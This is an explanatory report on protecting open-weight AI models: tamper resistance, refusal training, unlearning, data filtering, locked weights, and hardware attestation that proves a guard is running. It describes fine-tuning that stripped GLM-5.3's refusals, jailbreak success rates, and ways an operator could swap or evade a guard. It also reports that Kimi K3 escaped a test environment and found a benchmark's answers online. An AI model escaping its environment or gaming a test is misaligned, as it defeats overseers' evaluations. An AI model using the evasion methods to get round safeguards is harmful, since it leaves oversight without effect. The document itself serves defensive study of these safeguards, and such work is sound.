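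Printed rules can still be wrong about what the sandbox does, as the file deleted from Jing's other drive showed. After each update, the owner can run the seven calls from the example policy with harmless test files and add an attempt to delete a file on another drive. If a call that should fail succeeds, the agent should stay off until the owner finds out why.

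## Building safeguards into the weights that survive modification

Every control in the invoice policy works because the firm chooses to use it. An owner who intends harm will install none of them, so the publisher of an open-weight model can restrain that owner only through the files it releases. The publisher has to build in these safeguards before release, because it can't change copies people have already downloaded.

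### Safeguards beside the model and in the weights

An *add-on safeguard* is software that runs beside the model, such as a guard model or a prompt filter. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such safeguards very valuable to release with an open-weight model, but trivial for users to disable. The safeguards mainly help owners who are willing to use them. These owners may never get round to choosing a filter, but will probably keep one that is on by default.

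A *weight-level safeguard* is trained into a model's weights. The same weights that produce a refusal also help to summarize an invoice, so the safeguard has no separate file. Unless special hardware blocks altered models, an owner can remove the safeguard by changing the weights, often through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples. This takes data, computing power and skill. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a publisher can only hope to make removal difficult. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

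### Measuring tamper resistance

*Tamper resistance* is how much data, computing and skill it takes to undo a safeguard by modifying the model. A tester can measure it by fixing a budget, B, and looking for the most harmful version of the model within that budget:

T(B) = the highest h(m) among all modifications m with cost(m) ≤ B and u(m) ≥ 0.9 × u₀

Here h(m) is the model's score on a test of harmful behaviour after modification m, u(m) is its score on a test of ordinary usefulness, and u₀ is its usefulness score before modification. The 0.9 means a modification counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its usefulness. A low T means high tamper resistance.

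Suppose a model scores 60 on the usefulness test, so the minimum is 54, and the budget is $2,000. A tester tries four modifications:

| Modification | Cost | Usefulness | Harm (0 to 1) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | 59 | 0.45 | Yes |
| B | $1,500 | 56 | 0.78 | Yes |
| C | $1,800 | 31 | 0.93 | No, the model has lost too much ability |
| D | $9,000 | 58 | 0.95 | No, too expensive |

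The result is 0.78. It would be 0.45 with a budget of $1,000 and 0.95 with $10,000, so a claim that a model "resists tampering" means little without the budget.

The usefulness condition excludes models that comply with requests for help with a crime but can no longer give competent help. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that without this condition, some modified models scored high on harm but had lost so much ability that they might be of little practical help to a criminal.

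Nobody can try every modification, so a measured T is only a minimum, which a better attack can raise. This helps explain a gap in the research that Casper and colleagues reviewed. Papers that present a new defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (each step adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of text), but when other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted several hundred steps.

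Skill is the hardest part of the budget to estimate, and only one person needs it, since others can download the altered model. A publisher should therefore base the budget on the best-equipped person who might share an altered copy, even if most people who misuse the model have no skill.

### Refusal training

Most publishers start by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The usual procedure has four steps:

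1. Collect harmful requests, along with harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.
2. Write a refusal for each harmful request and a useful answer for each harmless one.
3. Train the model to make these responses more likely.
4. Have people or another model compare pairs of new responses, and train the model towards the better ones.

Adding safeguards late in training takes little compute compared with the rest of training, and it works against users who ask openly and don't modify the model. But it changes which requests the model complies with and leaves most of its abilities intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. Further fine-tuning on a few examples can restore a hidden ability. The paper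 reports that safeguards added this late have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Publishers can't assume that more safety training makes a model harder to tamper with. Hossain and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This training seemed to affect tamper resistance in opposite directions for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

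### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself from a model that has already acquired it. *Circuit breaking*, one of the strongest methods in earlier comparisons, works on the model's activations:

1. Collect one set of harmful texts and one set of harmless texts.
2. Run the original model on both sets and save its activations at several layers.
3. Train an adapter so that the activations stay the same for harmless text and become unrelated to the original ones for harmful text.
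4. Merge the adapter into the model's weights before release, because an owner could simply delete a separate one.

The training minimises a sum of two terms:

a × ‖new − old‖² on harmless text + b × max(0, cos(new, old)) on harmful text

The first term penalises any change in the activations. The second penalises similarity to the old activations, and reaches zero when the old and new activations are at right angles. For example, if the old activations were (3, 4), new activations of (4, −3) would make the second term zero, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The coefficients a and b set the balance between preserving useful behaviour and disrupting harmful behaviour.

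Latent adversarial training, a later addition, makes the training harder by disturbing the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to avoid it anyway. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it made circuit breaking somewhat more resistant to certain hostile prompts but otherwise made little difference.

Both methods make dangerous knowledge harder to reach without necessarily deleting it. As Casper and colleagues point out, knowledge a model has absorbed is hard to remove. Fine-tuning can provide another way to reach whatever is left.

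### Training against simulated tampering

If fine-tuning undoes a safeguard, a publisher can rehearse the attack during training. TAR, a method that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, does this in rounds:

1. Copy the current weights.
2. Fine-tune the copy for a number of steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less and ordinary tasks still go well.
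5. Discard the copy and start again with a different simulated attack.

In symbols, the method looks for weights w that minimise:

ordinary loss(w) + λ × harm(attack(w))

The publisher uses λ to set how much ordinary performance to give up for resistance. The second term approximates the definition of tamper resistance, but it uses a sample of attacks instead of the worst one, and a real attacker can pick an attack outside that sample.

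TAR also requires a lot of computation. If each simulated attack takes 50 steps, every update to the original model takes more than 50 steps of computation. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments for this reason and because it was delicate to run. They cite two earlier studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and also damaged the model, which wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. TAR's main contribution now is the idea of including the attack in training.

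### The TamperBench results

Hossain and colleagues set out to replace each developer's own test with a common one. Their choices correspond to the parts of the definition:

| Part of the definition | Choice in TamperBench |
|---|---|
| Harm | StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly a response meets a harmful request |
| Modifications | Nine kinds, from hostile changes to harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident |
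| Budget | 40 trials with different settings for each kind of tampering on each model |
| Usefulness | A drop of at most 10% on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning |

The tests covered 21 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of the same Llama model, each with an added defence, such as circuit breaking, latent adversarial training or TAR. The developers of those defences published the protected weights, so a poor result can't be due to testers recreating a defence incorrectly.

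Every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74, including the one protected by TAR. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss of usefulness, the scores rose, especially for two small Qwen models.

The 40 trials probably matter a great deal, because a defence can look strong against an attack with one set of settings and fail when somebody changes them. A developer who tests only a few settings may therefore honestly report durability that the defence doesn't have. TamperBench shows that none of the five defences held up against a moderately thorough search of attack settings. It doesn't count the steps each defence survives, so it can't refute a particular claim of, say, 5,000 steps.

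The harm score measures whether a response looks compliant and convincing, but a convincing answer from a model of this size may still be wrong. The study also focuses on models that have learned dangerous material and refuse to share it, which leaves open how well a model resists modification if it never learned that material.

### What it cost to remove GLM-5.3's refusals

The effort needed to tamper with a model's safeguards matters more when the model can do serious damage. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September, concludes that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had earlier restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because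 it had the same ability.

Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, lists the main results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of a program from a set of open-source projects | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test, so GLM-5.3 can do something GLM-5.2 couldn't. In a separate trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

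CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 from the same month sounds less alarming, placing the model about four months behind the best US models on cyber skills, with 61.1% against 100% on the first of the two tests. CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, so its percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's. The two accounts are also more compatible than they seem, because Mythos Preview was five months old by then.

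GLM-5.3 refuses open requests for help with an attack, but in simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of Claude's advantage comes from hosting. Vonk explains that two of the three techniques are impossible with a hosted model because the provider controls which parts of it customers can access. Those two would become possible if someone published Claude's weights.

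Anthropic also removed the refusals from the weights, which took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. The share of clearly harmful requests the model refused fell from more than 90% to between 2 and 12%, and it did no worse on science questions. The widely repeated figure of $1,200 is Anthropic's estimate for a team that has done the job before and would need about 600 hours.

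A budget of $4,400 was enough to remove most of the safeguard while keeping the model useful, at least on the one ability Vonk mentions. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so anyone who can afford to run it can probably afford to alter it. Most people wouldn't have to alter it themselves, because modified versions were online within days of the release.

Anthropic sells a competing product, and Vonk warns readers to keep that in mind. CAISI has no such interest, and it also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports a stronger objection from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. He argues that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out, and that this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is short, and victims often can't tell which model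 an attacker used. The lack of known attacks is a reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster, but it is little evidence that the safeguards work or that they don't. Fasano and colleagues themselves note that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

### Filtering the training data

A publisher can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with material related to biological threats by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

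Their full filter has two stages:

1. A simple program looks for terms on a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the topic. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. This settles the matter for about 91% of documents at very little cost.
2. A small classifier reads each remaining document and estimates the probability that its content is dangerous. If the estimate is above a threshold, the document goes. The classifier learned from about 198,000 examples, some labelled by experts, including general biology texts that it should leave alone.

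Filtering took a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model, so the computing required is not a good reason to skip filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stronger version that skips the classifier and removes every document the word list flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

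The filtered models did poorly on questions about the dangerous topic, as intended. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about that topic, more than ten times as much as models with circuit breaking and similar defences could. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

The attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which the models were originally trained. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so attacking a model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One data-centre processor can do that in under a day, for less than $50 at the hourly price implied by Anthropic's figures. The cost rises with the size of the model, and an attacker also has to collect suitable text and know how to use it. Even so, the experiment shows resistance only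 to an attack on a modest budget, and doesn't test what a better-funded attacker could achieve.

The finding about other abilities also has limits. The word list removed many harmless documents, and a researcher with a legitimate interest in the filtered topics would find the model less helpful. O'Brien and colleagues also kept the models deliberately weak, stopping training once the unfiltered version got half the questions right on a four-choice test of the topic, where guessing would get a quarter. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering. If they do, a publisher may discover only after a long and expensive training run that its filtering wasn't thorough enough.

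Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite work by Wallace and colleagues in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Results are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. The evidence suggests that filtering works best when a publisher removes an entire field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. It may be especially hard in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

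### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried data removal on a model near the frontier. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from both the training texts and the practice environments where the model learns by trial and error. It said it wanted to keep general coding skill while avoiding the release of open weights that would raise the absolute limit of what such models can do in cyberattacks.

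Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of attacking real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The score rose by 47.7 points from one model to the next and would have risen by 57.2 without the removal, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase.

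The effect may be small because much of the ability to attack software comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The timing of the removal may also matter. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training their models, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training on top. K3.1 Pro therefore started with whatever Kimi K3 already knew about hacking.

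Moonshot succeeded narrowly by its own standard. The released model doesn't beat DeepSeek's on this test, but it would have without the removal. An attacker gains little from restoring the missing skill because a stronger open-weight model is already available. The benefit to the public is also limited, because Moonshot's removal doesn't affect DeepSeek's model.

The scores measure the model as Moonshot released it. To measure tamper resistance, a tester would have to fine-tune it on hacking material and see how much training it takes to get from 81% back to 90.5%. Closing the gap could take fairly little training if the model lacks only some practice, and more if it lacks knowledge that takes a great deal of text to learn.

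Data removal also hinders defenders. According to InternetUA, Moonshot believes open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations check their own software. A firm that uses Kimi K3.1 Pro for this will miss some flaws that the unfiltered version would have found.

### Leaving out part of the model

If a publisher can confine an ability to a separate part of the model, it can withhold that part and release the rest. This is easy when the part is a separate file. For example, Meta supplies Muse Glimmer's image encoder separately from its language model, so it could have left the encoder out and released a model that reads text but not pictures.

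Knowledge of a topic normally spreads through all the weights. To separate it, the publisher has to plan for this during training:

1. Reserve a group of weights for the restricted topic.
2. Label the training texts on that topic, with a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.
3. When the model learns from a labelled text, change only the reserved weights. When it learns from any other text, change the rest.
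4. Delete the reserved weights from the copy for public release.

The advantage over filtering is that one training run produces two models. The publisher can keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers, such as vaccine researchers, and publish the reduced one. With filtering, it would have to train a second model to serve those customers.

The separation depends on accurate labels. If the filter misses a text on the restricted topic, the model stores that knowledge in its ordinary weights, which are released publicly. Some dangerous abilities may also develop from harmless texts that no filter would label. A publisher would therefore have to test the reduced model as it would a filtered one, by fine-tuning it within a stated budget. Hacking would be difficult to separate here too, because most of the skill is programming knowledge that the publisher wants to keep.

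### Agents that look up what they were never taught

The invoice agent looks up today's exchange rate, which isn't in its weights, and uses it as it would a figure learned in training. An agent can do the same with material that a publisher removed from its training data, either by searching the web or, even offline, by reading papers that its owner saved to disk.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information in the text they were given. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts how a model processes harmful text, wherever that text comes from. The two methods therefore complement each other, since filtering makes fine-tuning harder and circuit breaking makes supplied documents less useful. But when the testers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the documents, none of the defences they tried worked, including the combination.

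A defender of filtering can reply that using a document well takes expertise. Someone who has learned a subject properly knows which papers to look for, notices when one is wrong and can fill in missing steps. An agent that never learned the subject may find the right page and misapply it, and a novice owner won't notice the mistake. If so, filtering still protects against unskilled misusers, who gain the most from a capable model.

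O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on single questions and supplied the relevant text, so the models never had to find a source or carry out a long task. The researchers also didn't train the models to act as agents. Their results show that a filtered model can answer from a passage it is given, but not whether it can plan a project from scattered papers, which is much harder.

Experiments with hacking give more reason for concern. The worm that Guan and colleagues built used published warnings to exploit flaws newer than its model's training. Constantin recounts that Kimi K3 went further in August, escaping from a test environment and finding a benchmark's answers online. Both models used facts they had never been taught. But neither had gone through the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues used, so both could combine the new facts with a broad knowledge of computers.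 A model with no knowledge of the field might do much worse.

A direct test would give novices a long task in the filtered field, with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous goal. Some would use a filtered agent and others an unfiltered one, both with the same web access. If both groups did equally well, filtering would add little protection in agents. If the group with the filtered agent did worse, the difference would show how much the missing expertise matters.

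Filtering training data is likely to be worth more against biological misuse than against hacking. Software flaws often come with public warnings, and an agent can try an attack on a copy of the program and see at once whether it worked, so looking things up can make up for a good deal of missing knowledge. In laboratory biology, a trial can take days, and much of the skill comes from having done the work before.

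## Proving to an outside party that safeguards are running

An insurer that covers the invoice agent's mistakes may require a particular model and guard. The firm can send a log that names both, but it controls the machine that wrote the log and could easily fake the entries without running the guard. A hash chain doesn't help if the entries were false when they were written. An inspection doesn't prove what runs later, because the firm can change the software after the inspector leaves.

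With *attestation*, the hardware signs a statement about which software is running on it. The insurer then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer rather than the firm's word.

### From start-up to signed report

Most recent office computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or protected part of the processor that holds secret keys and stores hashes. The manufacturer embeds one key permanently, according to the Linux company SUSE, so that others can recognise a genuine TPM. Another key signs reports. Attestation then takes five steps:

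1. The first code to run after power-on is in read-only memory. It hashes the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, before running it. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel for programs and other files.
2. The TPM adds each hash to a register: new value = H(old value, hash of the file). Software can add to this register but can't set it to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it. The computer also keeps an ordinary list of the individual hashes.
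3. The verifier, who may be the insurer or a specialist it hires, sends a random number that it has never used before, called a *nonce*.
4. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register's value. The result is a *quote*.
5. The verifier checks the signature, recalculates the register's value from the list of hashes, and compares each hash with an approved one.

*RFC 9334*, the IETF's widely used description of attestation, explains that the approved hashes usually come from whoever supplies the software. They are easier to obtain for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the file and hash it.

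The approved list has to cover everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes checking the model, the tools and a hash of the standing instructions, and refusing to run the agent if any of them differs. The invoice agent's list would also need the guard, the harness and the settings file. ATI's checks exist only in a simulation. They run inside the same program as the agent, with no hardware signature, so they wouldn't stop a machine controller who rewrites that program.

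### A replaced guard file

Suppose the approved hash of the guard's file begins with 8c41. An administrator at the firm is tired of false alarms and swaps the file for a model that calls every action safe. The new file's hash begins with e07b. The kernel hashes the file when the guard program opens it, and the TPM adds the result to the register. The administrator can try to hide the swap in several ways:

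| Attempt | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | e07b isn't on the approved list |
| Change e07b to 8c41 in the list of hashes | The list no longer produces the signed register value |
| Send last week's quote | It contains last week's nonce |
| Write a new quote | The signature doesn't come from a genuine TPM |
| Put the old file back before the check | The register still includes e07b |

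If the administrator puts the old file back and restarts the computer, the next quote won't show that the file was changed. Frequent checks make such a change harder to hide. Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* describes Keylime, a program that keeps requesting quotes while a machine runs and compares the hashes each time.

The example also assumes that the kernel hashes the guard's weights. Linux measures only the files its policy covers, and common policies focus on programs, so someone may have to add the weights. Hashing a 4 GB guard takes about four seconds at 1 GB a second, but Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* warns that measuring large numbers of files can slow a machine significantly. Keylime can therefore ignore changes in chosen files or folders. If the firm excludes the guard's folder, Keylime won't report the swap, so the insurer needs to control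 the exclusions as well as the approved hashes.

### What a valid report leaves open

A firm could produce a valid report showing that a guard is running even if the guard is ineffective. Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe actions in the injection test described earlier, but its hash can be verified like any other file's. A hijacked agent also passes, because the attacker has changed what the agent reads without changing the software.

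Another gap is that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools, as *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out. If the harness loads add-ons while it runs, either the approved list has to include them or the harness has to refuse any that aren't on it.

The report may also miss a second agent on the same computer. A strict list of approved programs would expose an unfamiliar harness, but an approved general-purpose program such as Python can load a model from a file that nobody measures. If the second agent is on another computer, the report can't reveal it. The insurer can detect some of this activity by comparing the agent's log with records the firm doesn't control. For example, a payment on the bank statement with no matching entry in the log came from a person or other software, and the firm should be able to explain which.

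### Trusted execution environments

A TPM records files as they load, but an administrator may be able to change a program in memory afterwards. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an isolated region of a processor or GPU that even the operating system can't read or alter. The hardware also signs a measurement of the code loaded there, so an outsider can check that measurement much as they would check a TPM quote.

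Servers have the TEEs best suited to language models. Intel offers its version, TDX, on Xeon processors from the fourth generation onwards and on a few from the third. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200 and B200 data-centre processors and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, but no gaming card. A computer with one of the listed cards also needs a TEE in its main processor, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains. That paper also notes that the H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted, a weakness Nvidia fixed in the next generation.

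Phones also have TEEs. Apple's Secure Enclave protects fingerprints and keys, and many Arm chips have a protected region called TrustZone, which researchers have used to run small language models. A desktop with an RTX 5090 has a TPM that can attest to the machine's start-up, but the graphics card, where the model runs, has no protected region.

The slowdown from a TEE depends heavily on the set-up:

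| Hardware | Model | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 with Intel TDX | Mistral-7B | 15% fewer tokens per second |
| One H100 with Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% fewer tokens per second |
| Four B200s with Intel TDX, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s with Intel TDX, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 3% |
| One B200 with Intel TDX, standard software | Not specified in the summary results | 35 to 39% |

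The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the slower speed. The table shows them as percentages of the normal speed, so its figures are lower. The first token took 22 to 28% longer to arrive.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the B200s and traced much of the delay to encrypted commands. Each command from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per generation step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the commands together. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting small slowdowns,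 but they ran each comparison on the same machine and published the unfavorable results too. A firm that runs standard software unchanged should expect slowdowns closer to those unfavorable results.

### Machines that are rarely or never online

Attestation needs a fresh challenge, but an auditor can deliver one without a network by bringing a nonce on a memory stick. The auditor can then take away the quote and the list of hashes and check them elsewhere. This check needs only the approved hashes and the manufacturer's certificates, which can be downloaded in advance.

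A machine that connects only occasionally can use what the IETF calls the passport model. A verifier checks the machine and returns a signed result, which the machine stores and shows to others later. A ship's computer, for example, could pass a check in port and present the result to a customer's system at sea. The result shows only the machine's state when it was checked, so the customer has to decide how old a result it will accept.

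The time between checks is difficult to cover. The machine could request a quote from its own TPM every hour, using the latest hash from the agent's log as the nonce, and add each quote to the log. Nobody could have prepared a given quote before the log reached that point. TPM quotes also include a count of restarts, so an auditor can spot a session for which the firm has no quote. The firm can't hide that session, though it may have an innocent explanation for the missing quote, such as a power cut.

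The IETF also describes a timer in protected hardware that forces a restart if the machine doesn't receive fresh, satisfactory results. The timer is meant to counter malware that blocks updates, but an organisation could use it to keep an offline agent from going unchecked for months. On a ship, though, a delayed inspection could trigger a restart that interrupts legitimate work.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

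A start-up report covers a whole machine, but someone who receives a message from an agent may want proof about that message. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for OpenClaw:

1. The agent's operator loads a public program into a TEE. The program contains the guard's code and handles everything that goes into and out of the agent.
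2. The hardware measures this program.
3. The operator adds the agent's private instructions, which outsiders never see.
4. After each response, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the request and the response.
5. The recipient compares the measurement with the public program and recalculates the hash.

The recipient rejected the proof in all 10 trials with altered guard code, all 100 with an altered response, and all 100 with an altered proof. Generating a response or running the guard took 25 to 38% longer with the trusted execution environment (TEE) than without it. Each proof added about a tenth of a second and could be checked offline in 5 milliseconds. The server was cheap at 19 cents an hour, but it cost more than 18 times as much as a basic one.

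Jin and colleagues stress that proving a guard ran doesn't prove safety. On a set of real chat messages, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe ones, and a dishonest operator can study the public guard to find wordings that get past it. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also bypass the guard, so the researchers suggest letting operators add only text instructions. Operators can also send other messages without a proof, so the system protects only recipients who refuse such messages.

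The TEE held the guard's code but no model weights. Both the agent's model and Llama Guard ran on outside companies' servers, so the experiment didn't test a fully local version. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that a firm could run both models in protected mode on a suitable server, but not on a gaming card.

An auditor can check an agent without a TEE by rerunning the declared model on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs, as *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes. This suits open-weight models because the auditor can download the same weights. Small numerical differences between graphics cards can change a few words, so a match shows only that the declared model probably produced the outputs. A larger problem for guards is that the check doesn't show when they ran. A firm could skip the guard during the job and run it that evening to fill in the log, and the auditor's outputs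 would still match.

A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a computation took place, without revealing its private inputs, so the auditor wouldn't have to run the model again. Jin and colleagues say this takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and the proof wouldn't by itself show that the guard ran before the action.

### Weights that run only with an authorised key

An outsider can use attestation to detect that a safeguard is missing. To prevent the model from running without one, a publisher could encrypt the weights. The user's hardware would first attest that it runs the approved software, and the publisher would then send a key that only the hardware's trusted execution environment (TEE) can use. The user would never hold a readable copy of the weights, and so couldn't train the refusals away.

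*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two stricter alternatives. One ties the weights to tiny physical differences between chips, so that they run correctly only on a particular chip. The other builds the weights permanently into a chip's circuits.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a locked model on consumer hardware. It ran encrypted models of up to 8 billion parameters inside TrustZone on an Orange Pi, a small, cheap computer. A simple version took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt with Llama 3 8B because it couldn't use the chip's AI accelerator. The final system shares the accelerator with ordinary programs and decrypts the weights while computing. Its first token came 5.2 to 28.3% later than without protection, and later tokens came 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly. The system was designed to keep a company's secret model from phone owners, but a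 publisher could use the same method to protect safety training.

Other designs depend more on the surrounding hardware. *CryptoTensors* (2025) encrypts each block of weights with a separate key and needs only Python to decrypt them. Without a TEE, the decrypted weights end up in ordinary memory, where an administrator can copy them. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts only part of the model and assumes that a TEE keeps the keys safe. *LLA* (2025) scrambles a model so that it works properly only on a processor with the right key. This requires changes to the processor's design.

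| Approach | Hardware | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|
| Protected mode on data-centre GPUs | Eight B200s | 397 billion parameters |
| TZ-LLM | Small Arm computer | 8 billion parameters |
| Proof of guardrail | Amazon server | None inside the TEE |
| AdaLoc, a lock on a small share of the weights | Key kept in protected storage | Large language models left for future work |

The AdaLoc entry comes from *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025). The 397-billion-parameter result shows that large models can run in protected mode, but not that a published model can stay locked when anyone can download it and attack it for as long as they like. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that encrypted weights and keys held in GPUs are promising, but that nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of the leading models. Z.ai, which publishes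 GLM-5.3, co-wrote that framework, so at least one major open-weight publisher has considered the idea.

A locked release is not open-weight in the sense used here, since people can download the file but can't freely run or modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise reserves the term for models that people can freely modify and fine-tune. A locked model could still work offline and keep invoices private. But its user couldn't train a probe on its activations unless the approved software allowed it, and if the key expired, the publisher could withdraw the model. People who run models locally to avoid depending on a company would lose much of what they wanted.

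### Physical access, older devices and unlocked copies

TEEs were designed largely for customers who rent someone else's server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that these customers still have to trust the cloud company to protect the hardware from physical attack. An auditor checking an owner's machine can't trust the owner in the same way, because the owner is the person being audited.

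In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, researchers captured data by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. The attack worked against current Intel and AMD trusted execution environments (TEEs) and also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, which depends on them, according to SecurityWeek. Intel (2025) replied that its protection already excluded such physical attacks. TZ-LLM and *LoREnc* exclude them too. Most office workers won't attach equipment to a memory bus, but a well-funded criminal group might. If it extracts a signing key, it can sign reports that the safeguards are running, whatever software the machine actually runs.

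Older equipment is another obstacle. Intel's first two generations of Xeon Scalable processors don't support TDX, and it is hard to justify replacing a server just to attest to a guard. Virtual machines are a problem even on new equipment. Microsoft says they can't pass its attestation check for newly enrolled devices, even with a virtual TPM, and Red Hat warns that a virtual TPM is only as trustworthy as the computer hosting it. A firm that isolates its agent's tools in a virtual machine should therefore attest the host.

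Locks also come too late for models that are already public. GLM-5.3 and its altered versions will keep circulating whatever Z.ai does next. A lock on a new model withholds only the capabilities that the best unlocked model lacks, and only until another publisher releases an equally capable model without a lock.

### Company fleets and personal computers

These limits matter least in an organisation that manages its own computers. The employer holds the administrator rights, knows which devices it owns and can replace those that can't attest. Much of the required technology already exists. Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health* describes how a Windows computer sends its TPM measurements to an attestation service, receives a report and passes it to the company's device-management system. The company's rules then allow or deny access to its files and services. Covering an agent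 means also measuring its model, guard and harness. This adds work because every update changes a hash, and updated machines fail the check until the new hash is on the approved list.

Attestation is most useful when something depends on the result. Keylime can send a machine an encrypted file that the machine can open only if it passes the checks. If that file holds the password for a supplier's website, a computer whose guard has been replaced never receives the password. In a higher-stakes example from the IETF, equipment at a chemical plant or on a power grid accepts commands only from devices that pass attestation. The same rule seems well suited to an agent that controls such equipment.

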